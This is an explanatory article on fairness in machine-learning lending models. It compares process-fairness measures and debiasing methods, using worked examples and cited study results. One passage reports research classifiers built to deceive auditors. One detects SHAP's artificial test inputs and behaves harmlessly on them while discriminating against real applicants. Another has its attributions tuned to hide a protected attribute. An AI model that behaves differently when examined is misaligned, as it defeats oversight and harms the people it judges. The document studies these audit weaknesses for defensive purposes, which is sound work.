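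A blind linear model is almost guaranteed to pass, because an attribution is the input's weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so two people with the same inputs have the same attributions whatever the weights are. The bank that decides by district would get a perfect score even though it approves 80% of A and 20% of B, because every northerner in A has a northern match in B with identical attributions, and the same is true in the south. The measure can detect a proxy so strong that close matches do not exist. On the Adult dataset of American incomes, for example, it always flagged "relationship", an input whose values include "husband" and "wife".

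Ferrara describes a method that does not need matching. An auditor trains a second classifier to predict people's group from the attributions behind their decisions, and takes success as a sign that the model's reasons differ between the groups. For the bank, the predictions would be right 80% of the time. But the test would also flag an employer who asks for engineering degrees, because more men than women hold them. The test is at least as strict as demographic parity, because attributions add up to the score, apart from a constant. If the groups had identical distributions of attributions, they would also have identical distributions of scores, and any common threshold would approve them at equal rates.

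### Training for consistent reasoning, and for equal outcomes

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, turned the measure into a training method. They match each person in the training data with the most similar person in the other group and penalise differences in attribution:

loss = prediction error + α × average of ‖e_A − e_B‖₁

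Here e_A and e_B are the attributions of a matched pair, the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences across inputs, and α sets the strength of the penalty. SHAP is too slow to run throughout training, so the method uses the model's slopes as attributions, and the researchers use SHAP only to evaluate the trained model. Checking with a second attribution method is useful because a model could learn to satisfy the first without changing much else.

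The experiments used seven datasets, including one synthetic dataset and three others that the researchers had resampled to enlarge the difference between groups. The arrows run from the results of ordinary training to those of training with the penalty. The last column shows the absolute difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Dataset | Accuracy | GPF_FAE | Demographic-parity gap |
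|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.1% → 84.0% | 0.013 → 0.747 | 0.180 → 0.154 |
| Bank (resampled) | 86.2% → 83.0% | 0.002 → 0.993 | 0.150 → 0.069 |
| COMPAS | 68.1% → 68.3% | 0.619 → 0.982 | 0.239 → 0.261 |
| Default (resampled) | 79.7% → 79.5% | 0.000 → 0.938 | 0.126 → 0.058 |
| KDD (resampled) | 94.0% → 92.8% | 0.000 → 0.952 | 0.104 → 0.026 |
| LSAT | 89.9% → 89.5% | 0.422 → 0.808 | 0.201 → 0.063 |
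| Synthetic | 88.6% → 87.2% | 0.049 → 1.000 | 0.336 → 0.222 |
| Mean | 84.4% → 83.5% | 0.158 → 0.917 | 0.191 → 0.122 |

On average, the process score rose from 0.158 to 0.917 and the gap shrank by about a third, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Blindness alone might have produced some of this gain, because the ordinary models took the protected attribute as an input and the study did not compare the method with blind models. In an earlier paper, Wang and colleagues found that sex was the only input in the Default data whose attributions differed between groups. Deleting it and retraining brought the process score close to 1, with an accuracy of 79.5%, the same as the more elaborate method.

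The results on COMPAS were the opposite, with nearly perfect consistency and a slightly larger gap. The ordinary network had shown no clear preference by race, so the penalty had little to remove. The gap presumably comes from inputs such as prior offences, which differ between the groups and so lead to different results even when the reasoning is consistent. Wang and colleagues call the remaining cause "dataset bias", but they measure it by the difference in recorded outcomes, which could reflect unfair policing, a real difference in behaviour, or both.

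They then trained for equal outcomes instead, applying three standard techniques for demographic parity to the same datasets: a penalty on the gap between groups, a formal constraint, and an adversary trained to predict the group. The gaps shrank substantially, but the process scores stayed near zero where they had been low and fell on COMPAS and LSAT, where they had been higher. The SHAP values for the protected attribute show why. After ordinary training, the attribute helped the advantaged group or had no clear effect, but with all three techniques it helped the disadvantaged group.

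In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained linear models on the protected attribute and inputs only weakly related to it, then set the attribute's weight by hand. At a weight of zero, the process score was close to 1 but a parity gap remained. Moving the weight in favour of the advantaged group widened the gap. Moving it the other way narrowed the gap at first, then widened it again once the model had overcompensated, and the process score fell throughout. If the other inputs leave group B ten points behind on average, a model that knows everyone's group can close the gap by adding about ten points to the score of everyone in group B.

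Wang and colleagues describe the result as an unfair process that offsets unfair data. That description depends on the inputs meaning the same thing in both groups. They do not in the car insurance example of Kusner and colleagues, where the aware model recovers each driver's true risk by subtracting $200 for members of the group that prefers red cars. That model would still fail GPF_FAE, because drivers with the same taste in cars get different attributions for group. The blind model would pass, even though it overcharges careful drivers who like red cars. A low score after demographic-parity training therefore does not show whether the model has learned to correct for a difference in what the inputs mean or to favour one group.

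### Matching people on merit

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) proposes Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), which matches people only on inputs that count as merit. This falls between matching on every input, which misses ordinary proxies, and matching on none, which treats every difference between groups as suspicious.

For lending, an input counts toward the match if it reflects the ability to repay, the law permits its use, and it is not a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Among real people in the other group with the same recorded outcome, each person's match is the one with the closest values on these inputs, so a borrower who repaid is compared with another who repaid.

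The attributions for both people use integrated gradients with a shared baseline b, the average of everyone who has the first person's group and outcome. To explain why the baseline is shared, Popoola and Sheppard compare two applicants who earn $60,000 and $62,000, from groups that average $50,000 and $55,000. If each group has its own baseline, the applicants are $10,000 and $7,000 above it, so the higher earner seems to get less credit for income even though the model treats income identically. With the first group's baseline for both, they are $10,000 and $12,000 above it.

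The method then scales each list of attributions to length one, so that only the relative importance of the inputs matters, and takes half the distance between the two lists:

CEC(x, x̃) = ½ ‖ IG(x; b)/‖IG(x; b)‖ − IG(x̃; b)/‖IG(x̃; b)‖ ‖

Here x̃ is the match. The result ranges from 0, when the attributions have identical proportions, to 1, when they are exact opposites. It is 0.28 for the two applicants who both scored 70, with attributions of (11, 9) and (5, 15).

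The list of merit inputs is debatable. For German Credit, Popoola and Sheppard include age, which is a protected characteristic in American lending law, although credit-scoring systems may use it in limited ways. For Adult, they include occupation, even though their general guidance leaves out some occupation categories because men and women are unevenly spread across them. They acknowledge that a different list would produce different matches and scores.

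They sorted people into four classes by whether a matched pair got the same decision and whether the model's reasoning was the same. They also trained a model with penalties for CEC and for violations of equalised odds, and compared it with an ordinary model and five debiasing algorithms on four datasets. These are the results for German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

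| Method | AUC | Odds gap | CEC | Same decision, different reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.735 | 0.210 | 0.559 | 67.9% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.512 | 0.339 | 0.536 | 90.7% |
| Hardt post-processing | 0.569 | 0.182 | 0.547 | 91.6% |
| Agarwal reductions | 0.620 | 0.212 | 0.544 | 89.9% |
| Lagrangian | 0.744 | 0.252 | 0.561 | 68.0% |
| Adversarial | 0.731 | 0.135 | 0.556 | 71.4% |
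| CEC training | 0.693 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 17.1% |

About 90% of people under three outcome-based methods got the same decision as their match for different reasons, compared with 17% under CEC training. The table gives little reason for alarm about the 90%. Those three methods did not make the reasoning less consistent, since their CEC scores are slightly lower than the ordinary model's. The share rose mainly because pairs that used to get different decisions for different reasons now got the same decision, which is what outcome-based methods are meant to achieve. The three models were also not clearly fair in their outcomes. Two had odds gaps at least as large as the ordinary model's, and all three predicted poorly.

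The success of CEC training on this dataset is also doubtful. German Credit contains 700 good risks and 300 bad ones, so a lender that approves everyone gets an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and the true positive rate) of 0.8235 and an odds gap of zero. In a separate experiment, training with the CEC penalty alone gave exactly those figures. Popoola and Sheppard read the zero gap as a sign that consistent reasoning naturally promotes equal outcomes, but a model that approves everyone would also have a zero gap. They note that a strong penalty pushes the model towards giving nearly everyone the same answer. The full method's F1 of 0.815 and tiny gaps suggest it may also have approved nearly everyone.

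The other datasets provide better evidence. On synthetic data, Agarwal's method cut the odds gap from 0.049 to 0.023 and remained highly accurate, but its CEC score rose from 0.293 to 0.624, so an outcome method did make attributions less consistent here. On Adult, CEC training cut the score from 0.478 to 0.083 and reduced AUC only from 0.907 to 0.876. A model that ignored its inputs could not reach that AUC. On American mortgage records from 2024, CEC training cut the share with the same decision but different reasons from 51% to 1%. However, the method trains on the same measure used to evaluate it, so it lacks the safeguard in the study by Wang and colleagues.

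Popoola and Sheppard have also published a related method, group counterfactual explanation training, in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026). The method explains each person's prediction twice, once against the average profile of each group, and penalises the difference between the explanations. On four datasets this reduced their measure of disparity by 65% to 82%, with almost no change in F1. But the two explanations concern one person and one model, so they can differ simply because the groups have different averages. The shared baseline in CEC is meant to avoid this problem. For a linear model, as their survey shows, the penalty depends on each input's weight multiplied by the difference between the group averages. It therefore discourages using any input on which the groups differ, which is closer to a rule against proxies than a test of consistent reasoning.

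That paper also measured how closely process and outcome fairness are related. Across 140 trained models, the odds gap explained only about 6% of the variation in explanation disparity. Some of the underlying results need checking, though, because the models reached an F1 of 0.967 on COMPAS, where other researchers get about 68% accuracy. This suggests that an input revealed the outcome or that the models were predicting something easier than reoffending.

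### Is it disparate treatment?

Popoola and Sheppard claim that giving people the same decision for different reasons is disparate treatment under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. They cite no court decision to support this, and their reference for the Act is an encyclopedia entry.

The claim is partly right. The Act covers every aspect of a credit transaction, so a lender that judged men by their credit scores and women by their employment history could not defend itself by pointing to equal approval rates. But a high CEC score does not show that a lender is doing this. Disparate treatment requires the protected attribute to be the reason for the difference, and attributions can differ for other reasons.

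Suppose a blind model adds income and education, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and the merit list includes only income. A man and a woman are both 0.1 above average on income, but he is 1 above average on education and she is 1 below. With the average applicant as the baseline, their attributions are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and the CEC score is 0.995, almost the maximum. Yet the lender applied one formula to both and did not know either person's sex. Popoola and Sheppard accept that differences in inputs leave some residual distance and say that the quality of the match limits it, but these two applicants already match perfectly on income, the only input on the merit list. If education is a proxy for sex, the woman may have a complaint about unequal effects, which would be a claim of disparate impact.

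The score also does not show which group the model treats worse, so a court could not use it to determine who has a claim. The finding by Wang and colleagues about demographic-parity training comes much closer to the legal definition, because there the model takes the protected attribute as an input and the attribute itself raises one group's scores.

### Models that mislead the auditor

All these measures assume that attributions describe what the deployed model does. Wang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Dimanov and colleagues adjusted trained models until the protected attribute's attribution was close to zero. Predictions changed little, and the models still failed the usual outcome criteria. Wang and colleagues argue that this adjustment improves the process because it reduces the attribute's influence, but they agree that a low attribution cannot establish fairness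 when proxies are available.

A lender could also deliberately deceive an auditor. SHAP often tests a model on artificial applicants made by combining values from different people, and some combinations are odd, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job. In another experiment from 2020, described in Popoola and Sheppard's survey, Slack and colleagues built a classifier that detected such applicants and applied a harmless rule to them while discriminating against real people, so SHAP's results made it look fair.

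The survey concludes that no audit based only on a model's inputs and outputs can certify a fair process, because an unfair model can give the same outputs as a fair one on every query the auditor makes. Such an audit can still catch a careless lender, but to rule out deception, the auditor needs the model's code and weights, and proof that the lender uses that model for its actual decisions.

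## What does each debiasing method do with group membership?

A lender that wants to close a gap between groups almost always needs to know who belongs to which group while it builds its model. Whether it also needs to know each new applicant's group depends on the method. Researchers usually sort debiasing methods by stage: pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing changes the finished model's outputs. The stage is only a rough guide to when a method uses group membership. One popular pre-processing method needs it for every decision, as do some in-processing methods, while other in-processing methods need it only during training.

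### Changing the training data

Reweighing makes some past cases count for more than others in training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record the weight

W = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

where the label is the recorded outcome, here whether the applicant would repay. The numerator is the share of records that a combination would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually has. In the lending example, half of the 2,000 applicants are in A, half would repay, and 30% are repayers in A, so A's repayers get a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83.

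| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| A, would default | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| B, would repay | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| B, would default | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |

After weighting, half of each group repays, so an applicant's group no longer helps predict repayment. If the training software can't handle weights, the lender can get much the same effect by duplicating some records and dropping others. Kamiran and Calders' preferred version, preferential sampling, duplicates and drops borderline cases, on the assumption that discrimination is most likely to have affected those cases.

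The lender needs the protected attribute only to compute the weights. It can then delete the attribute and train a blind model. A method that uses the attribute in training but produces a blind model is usually called a disparate learning process. Kamiran and Calders chose this design because they thought that a model with access to group membership at decision time might offset one kind of discrimination with another, for which its user could be legally accountable. They also found it contradictory to use the attribute explicitly when the goal is to make decisions that do not depend on it.

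Reweighing works very well for the bank whose officers approved 60% of A and 40% of B, and whose model imitated them using only the applicant's district. The weights are the same as in the table. After weighting, the approval rate is 50% in both districts, so the records provide no basis for a model trained on them to favour the north.

Reweighing works less well when the other inputs explain the difference between the groups. If the lender's inputs correctly identified every repayer, reweighing would change nothing, because a perfect model fits the records whatever their weights are. The model would still approve 60% of A and 40% of B. Reweighing removes the benefit of inferring group membership from proxies, but it does not guarantee demographic parity among real applicants, whose base rates still differ.

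The formula does not necessarily give the best weights either. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates. Each candidate was a list of weights between 0 and 2, one for each combination of group and label. Across eleven datasets, the evolved weights could produce better trade-offs between fairness and predictive performance, and they beat the alternatives on the most datasets when the aim was demographic parity.

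Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes the labels themselves. The number of labels to change in each group is

M = gap × (size of A) × (size of B) / (total size)

which in the lending example is 0.2 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 100. The lender first trains an ordinary model to rank everyone. It then marks the 100 highest-scoring defaulters in B as repayers and the 100 lowest-scoring repayers in A as defaulters, and trains a new model on the altered records. Choosing people near the borderline limits the damage to accuracy. Like reweighing, the method can produce a blind model.

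Whether altered labels are acceptable depends on what the labels record. In hiring data, the label is often a past manager's decision, and if the manager was biased, the new label may be closer to the right answer. In lending, the label is a fact about a debt, so relabelling trains the model on 100 false repayments and 100 false defaults. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, describes another version, which changes labels so that similar individuals have similar labels.

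In Kamiran and Calders' experiments, deleting the attribute alone did not reliably reduce the gap between men and women. On Dutch census data, leaving out sex reduced a decision tree's gap from 34.9 to 17.9 percentage points. On American census data, the gap was 16.5 points with sex and 16.7 without it. Preferential sampling cut the American gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. The debiasing methods produced very similar results whether or not the models could use sex when making predictions.

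The disparate impact remover alters each input until it has a similar distribution in both groups, while keeping everyone's rank within their own group. The idea behind *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) is that if nobody can predict a person's group from the inputs, no classifier that uses only those inputs can produce a large gap. Suppose the applicant at the 70th percentile of income earns $60,000 in group A and $50,000 in group B. The lender could record both incomes as $55,000. The lender can also move the incomes only part of the way, which removes less of the disparity but distorts the data less.

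The lender has to know every new applicant's group to find the right percentile. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) notes that the method's implementation modifies the test data as well as the training data. If an applicant from group A and an applicant from group B both earn $55,000, they will generally be at different percentiles within their groups, so the lender will record different incomes for them and may give them different answers. The system as a whole therefore uses group membership, even if the final model does not. The method also adjusts each input separately, so a combination of inputs can still reveal an applicant's group.

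FairMask is another pre-processing method that acts just before a decision. It uses a second model to adjust the protected attribute before classification, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares it with seven other established methods. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) names two advantages of pre-processing: it works with any kind of model, and it makes it easier to comply with privacy rules. The disparate impact remover works with any kind of model but hardly makes privacy compliance easier, since the lender must collect a protected attribute from every applicant.

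### Changing the training

In-processing methods penalize unfairness during training. Agarwal and colleagues introduced one of the best known, the reductions approach, in 2018. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) describes it as turning fair classification into a series of ordinary classification problems with weighted records.

Suppose each wrong decision carries a penalty of 1. To move towards demographic parity, the lender adds 0.2 to the penalty for approving anyone in A and subtracts 0.2 from the penalty for approving anyone in B. For a repayer in A, the penalty is then 1 for refusal and 0.2 for approval, so the record has a weight of 0.8 in favour of approval. By the same arithmetic, A's defaulters have a weight of 1.2 in favour of refusal, B's repayers 1.2 in favour of approval, and B's defaulters 0.8 in favour of refusal.

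These weights are the same as those from reweighing, apart from a common factor of 0.96. But reweighing computes its weights once, from the base rates, while the reductions approach trains a model, measures the remaining gap, adjusts the charge and trains again. If the charge rises above 1, repayers in A start to count in favour of refusal, as if the lender had relabelled them as defaulters. For equalised odds, the lender sets separate charges for repayers and defaulters.

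The finished classifier is usually a mixture of the models from different rounds, with one chosen at random for each decision. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers by chance, even if none of the models uses group membership as an input.

Adversarial debiasing, which Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell proposed in 2018, trains two models together. A predictor estimates repayment, and an adversary estimates the applicant's group from the predictor's output. In simplified form, the predictor minimises

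loss = prediction error − α × adversary's error

where α sets the strength of the fairness term. If the adversary saw only the example lender's decisions, its best strategy would be to guess A for everyone approved and B for everyone declined. It would be right about 560 people in A and 630 in B, or 59.5% of the total. Under demographic parity it could do no better than 50%. To aim for equalised odds, the developer also gives the adversary the true label, so that it can succeed only if the outputs differ between groups among people with the same outcome.

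In adversarial debiasing, only the adversary needs the protected attribute, and the lender can discard the adversary after training. In the reductions approach, only the penalties depend on the attribute, and they can also be discarded after training. Either method can therefore produce a blind model, but neither requires the model to be blind. The models that Wang and colleagues trained, for example, took the attribute as an input. An auditor can't tell from the name of an in-processing method whether the deployed model is blind, so they have to check the model's list of inputs.

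### Changing the finished model's outputs

Post-processing doesn't change the model, so a lender can apply it to a model bought from another company. Defrance and colleagues point out that pre-processing is impossible in that case without the training data. But post-processing usually needs the protected attribute both to work out the correction and to apply it to each person.

Group-specific thresholds are the simplest form. They can achieve equal opportunity as well as demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the lender lowers B's cut-off until it approves 320 of B's 400 good borrowers, a true positive rate of 80%, the same as in A. One fixed cut-off per group is enough for either criterion if scores are fine-grained.

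Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because both the true and false positive rates must match across groups. Each possible cut-off gives a group one pair of rates, and the two groups may have no useful pair in common. Hardt and colleagues solve this by using two cut-offs within a group. The lender approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between.

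A lender that has only yes-or-no decisions can reach equalised odds by changing some of them at random. In the example, it rejects a share a of the approved applicants in A and approves a share b of the rejected applicants in B. The rates match when

0.80 × (1 − a) = 0.70 + 0.30 × b

0.20 × (1 − a) = 0.15 + 0.85 × b

The first equation concerns people who would repay, and the second concerns people who would default. The solution is a = 11.3% and b = 3.2%.

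| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 480 | 426 | 280 | 284 |
| Approved, would default | 80 | 71 | 90 | 106 |
| Total approved | 560 | 497 | 370 | 390 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 71.0% | 70% | 71.0% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 17.7% | 15% | 17.7% |
| PPV | 86% | 86% | 76% | 73% |

Accuracy falls from 79.5% to 76.6%. The selection-rate ratio rises from 0.66 to 0.79, still below the four-fifths benchmark, and the gap in PPV widens. Most of the change comes from making group A worse off. About 54 good borrowers in A lose their loans. Only four good borrowers in B gain loans, as do about 16 people in B who will default.

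Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the corrected classifier's performance is limited by the group it predicts worst, which gives the lender a reason to collect better data on B. The argument is reasonable, but until the lender acts, much of the harm falls on the 54 borrowers in A. The lender would usually do better using scores, which carry more information than yes-or-no decisions and let it change the borderline cases first.

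According to *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), random decisions may also be impractical for loans, because an applicant could apply again. If the lender made a new random draw each time, a rejected applicant in B who applied ten more times would have a 28% chance of being approved at least once.

Post-processing can remove group membership from a decision or introduce it, and the results alone may not show which. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two constructed cases, which we can imagine as two lenders. G is 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The first lender scores people by G + R, where R reflects their past financial behaviour. It infers G from a perfect proxy, such as the language spoken at home. The second lender scores people by their wealth, W, which differs between the groups and is the only thing that affects repayment.

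Hardt and colleagues choose the distributions so that score, group and outcome are related in the same way in both cases, which means no test based only on those three could tell the two lenders apart. The best correction for equalised odds is therefore to subtract G from the score in both cases. The lender that used language then has a score of R, and its decisions no longer depend on group, while the lender that used wealth has a score of W − G, which makes its decisions depend on group for the first time.

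Reject-option classification changes only the decisions that the model is least sure about. The textbook chapter *Post-processing Algorithms* explains that the method assumes bias is most likely to affect ambiguous cases. It defines a critical region of people for whom

max(p, 1 − p) ≤ θ

where p is the predicted chance of the favourable outcome. With θ = 0.6, the region runs from 40% to 60%. The lender approves everyone from B in the region and refuses everyone from A, and widens or narrows the region to approach demographic parity. In effect, this means a cut-off of 40% for B and 60% for A. The method avoids randomness, but it treats two people with a score of 50% differently solely because of their group.

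### How the families compare

*ABCFair* compared ten methods in 2024: four pre-processing methods, five in-processing methods and one that sets group-specific thresholds. One set of tests used American census surveys to predict who had public health insurance. Defrance and colleagues set limits on the gap between groups and recorded how well each method predicted within those limits.

Which method did best depended on whether the researchers evaluated decisions or scores. When they evaluated yes-or-no decisions under demographic parity, the threshold method had an accuracy of 78% to 79%, about the same as the unconstrained model's 78.8%. Reductions had an accuracy of 72.3% at most of the fairness limits and 49.6% at some of the strictest. When they evaluated scores, the threshold method's AUC was about 0.70 or lower, compared with 0.812 for the unconstrained model, because the method produces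 decisions rather than a ranking. Fairret with a projection penalty, an in-processing method designed for scores, kept an AUC of 0.812 at every limit. A bank that automates its decisions and a court that shows scores to a judge could therefore reasonably choose different methods.

Pre-processing methods struggled to reach the strictest limits, probably because they alter the data without measuring the gap in the resulting model. Yet developers seem to prefer them. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found pre-processing in 37.9% of the GitHub projects it studied and post-processing in 17.2%. Defrance and colleagues cite Cruz and Hardt's finding that no pre-processing or in-processing method achieves a better trade-off than well-chosen group-specific thresholds.

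These comparisons take the recorded labels as correct. *ABCFair* also used a dataset of 856 students with two labels each: a human guess about whether the student would succeed and the student's actual result. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses, which were biased. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses, as is usual, but more accurate when judged against the actual results. The methods with the best conventional trade-off between fairness and accuracy did worse when judged against the actual results. The dataset is small, but the result supports relabelling when the labels record human judgements. It also means that a benchmark with biased labels can rank the methods in the wrong order.

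### Whose decisions change

Two methods can have the same accuracy and the same gap between groups but help and harm different people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained an ordinary neural network on each of five datasets and then applied several debiasing methods. They measured how far the methods agreed about whose decisions to change:

overlap = (people whose decision every method changed) / (people whose decision at least one method changed)

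The overlap was below 9% on every dataset, for both demographic parity and equalised odds.

This figure somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. The models matched only roughly, and the reductions method was often five or more points less accurate than the others. One unusual method is enough to make the overlap small. On a dataset of credit-card customers, reject-option classification changed 0.4% of decisions and reductions changed 18.4%, so the overlap for demographic parity could hardly have exceeded 2%, and it was in fact below that. But on the other datasets, differences in how many decisions each method changed cannot explain such a low figure.

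Krco and colleagues also trained each method ten times, and they tested the demographic-parity methods on the Adult dataset. The pre-processing method "fair representations" re-encodes the inputs to hide group membership while keeping information about the outcome.

| Method | Decisions changed in an average run | Decisions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% |
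| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Reductions | 18.9% | 0.1% |
| Group-specific thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Reject option | 11.2% | 11.2% |

With the first three methods, whether debiasing changes a particular person's result depends largely on chance in training, so a lender would find it hard to give that person a satisfactory reason. The two post-processing methods are far more consistent, because they start from the same finished model and follow a nearly fixed rule. They are also the two methods that always use the protected attribute at decision time, so a lender that wants consistent decisions may have to use that attribute to make them.

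The methods also differ in whether they narrow the gap by giving one group more favourable predictions or the other group fewer. The ordinary model on Adult gave the favourable prediction, a high income, to 27.9% of men and 8.8% of women. Fair representations brought the rates to 17.4% and 17.9%, and adversarial debiasing to 14.5% and 14.1%. Reject-option classification brought them to 9.3% and 8.8%, reaching near-parity without raising the women's rate, apparently because the version in this study changed only men's decisions. The three models' accuracies were within 1.5 points of each other, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap between the groups would probably have missed this difference.

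*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a similar result from computer vision, where debiasing methods improved fairness by worsening performance for every group. An organisation with a fixed number of jobs or loans has another reason to check, because a method that halves approvals would leave some unallocated, and someone would then have to allocate them by a different rule.

Equal rates overall can also hide gaps within smaller groups. Most of the models on Adult had a selection-rate ratio of about 0.9 or higher between men and women, but among people under 26 the ratio was generally below 0.5. Reject-option classification did slightly better for this age group. Over 37% of the changes that reductions made did nothing for parity, because they changed a man's prediction to positive or a woman's to negative. Krco and colleagues note that such changes may still help maintain accuracy.

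### The methods side by side

Someone choosing a method can't rely on the software's documentation to explain these differences. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of popular toolkits. For AIF360, IBM's toolkit, they found no description of the overall approach or the fairness criterion for either reweighing or the disparate impact remover.

The last column of the table below gives the result of the blindness test for the whole system, including any step before or after the model. The entries for reweighing and relabelling are for systems where the developer leaves the attribute out of the model's inputs.

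| Method | Criterion it serves | Attribute needed to build the system? | Attribute needed at decision time? | Can group alone change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Demographic parity | Yes | No | No |
| Relabelling | Demographic parity | Yes | No | No |
| Disparate impact remover | Demographic parity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reductions | Demographic parity, equalised odds and others | Yes | Optional | Only if the model is aware |
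| Adversarial debiasing | Demographic parity or equalised odds | Yes | Optional | Only if the model is aware |
| Group-specific thresholds | Demographic parity or equal opportunity | Yes, to set the cut-offs | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | Equalised odds | Yes, to set the correction | Yes | Yes |
| Reject option | Demographic parity | Yes, to set the critical region | Yes | Yes |

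## What is lost when the model may not see group membership?

A disparate learning process, which uses group membership in training but produces a blind model, seems to satisfy both kinds of fairness. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argued in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that a blind model generally makes more mistakes than necessary at any given level of parity, and that it narrows the gap by favouring people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it. Studies of lending have measured another drawback, which arises even when a lender isn't trying to equalise anything. If people with the same inputs repay at different rates depending on their group, a blind model misjudges both groups.

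### Why separate cut-offs make the fewest mistakes

Suppose a lender approves 560 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 370 of 1,000 in group B, as in the running example. Unlike the lender in that example, it has a score equal to each applicant's true chance of repayment given everything it knows, including group. It approves everyone who scores above 50%, which maximises accuracy. It now wants equal approval rates with as few extra mistakes as possible.

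To close the gap, it has to reverse 190 decisions, by refusing people in A, approving people in B, or both. Approving someone with a chance p of repaying is right with probability p, and refusing them is right with probability 1 − p. Reversing a refusal therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Approving someone with a 45% chance of repaying, instead of refusing them, loses 0.1 correct decisions on average. For someone with a 20% chance, the loss is 0.6. Refusing someone with a 55% chance, instead of approving them, also loses 0.1. The smallest losses therefore come from approving the highest-scoring refusals in B and refusing the lowest-scoring approvals in A. Once the lender has made the 190 changes with the smallest losses, everyone it approves in a group scores higher than everyone it refuses in that group, so each group has a single cut-off.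 Because the groups are equally large, the two cut-offs are equally far from 50%, perhaps at 56% for A and 44% for B.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already proved that group-specific thresholds are optimal under exact parity. Lipton and colleagues extended the result to lenders that only want to narrow the gap, for example to meet the four-fifths benchmark. The result also holds when the lender can approve only a fixed number of people. Group-specific thresholds remain optimal even if the lender adds a rule that nobody in B may lose a loan they would otherwise have received, though that rule may change the cut-offs.

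A disparate learning process can do no better than the two cut-offs, which select the people in each group who are most likely to repay. A blind model that approves the same number of people in each group can match their expected accuracy only by approving the same people. If it approves anyone else, it replaces a better prospect with a worse one, and its expected accuracy is lower.

The theorem assumes that the lender knows the true probabilities. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that real data may be too unbalanced or unrepresentative to estimate them well, and a lender with few past borrowers from B could set B's cut-off badly. The theorem also measures accuracy against recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased. Finally, it gives no value to blindness itself, so someone who thinks it wrong to judge people by race or sex can accept the proof and still prefer the blind model despite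 its extra mistakes.

### How a blind model works out who belongs to which group

If a blind model can't apply two cut-offs, how does it narrow the gap at all? Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, derived a formula for the most accurate fair classifier, both with and without access to group membership. Let p be an applicant's chance of repaying and r the applicant's chance of belonging to A, both judged from the ordinary inputs alone. For demographic parity between two equally large groups, the best blind rule is to approve the applicant if

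p > ½ + λ(2r − 1)

where λ is larger the more of the gap the lender has to close. Each applicant faces a personal cut-off that depends on how much they look like a member of A. With λ = 0.1, the cut-off is 58% for someone whose inputs suggest a 90% chance of being in A, and 42% for someone whose inputs suggest a 10% chance. A member of B who looks like a member of A, and has a 50% chance of repaying, is refused. A member of A with the same chance of repaying who looks like a member of B gets the loan.

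Now suppose one of the inputs reveals group membership perfectly, as the language an applicant speaks at home might. Then r is always 1 or 0, and the formula gives a cut-off of ½ + λ for everyone in A and ½ − λ for everyone in B. These are the group-specific thresholds of the aware model. Lipton and colleagues make the same point more generally. If some calculation g recovers the group G from the ordinary inputs X, then any aware model F(X, G) can be rewritten as a blind one:

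F̃(X) = F(X, g(X))

The rewritten model passes the blindness test because group membership is not one of its inputs, but it makes the same decisions as the aware model. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be no less suspect in law than the aware model. They admit that perfect proxies are unlikely, but warn that developers have a bad incentive to add inputs that predict group membership, because these can improve a disparate learning process even if they carry no information about repayment.

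When proxies are imperfect, some of the adjustment goes to the wrong people, so the lender may need a larger λ to close the same gap. Hou and Zhang compared the two settings for equal opportunity. With access to group membership, λ stays below a fixed limit however small a gap the lender tolerates. Without it, in the worst cases, λ grows in inverse proportion to the tolerated gap, so halving the gap doubles the adjustment. They conclude that a blind model under a very strict fairness limit may lose all useful predictive power. The dependence on r also extends to more than two groups and to other criteria. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that, for demographic parity and several criteria based on error rates, the best correction depends on a weighted sum of a person's probabilities of belonging to each group.

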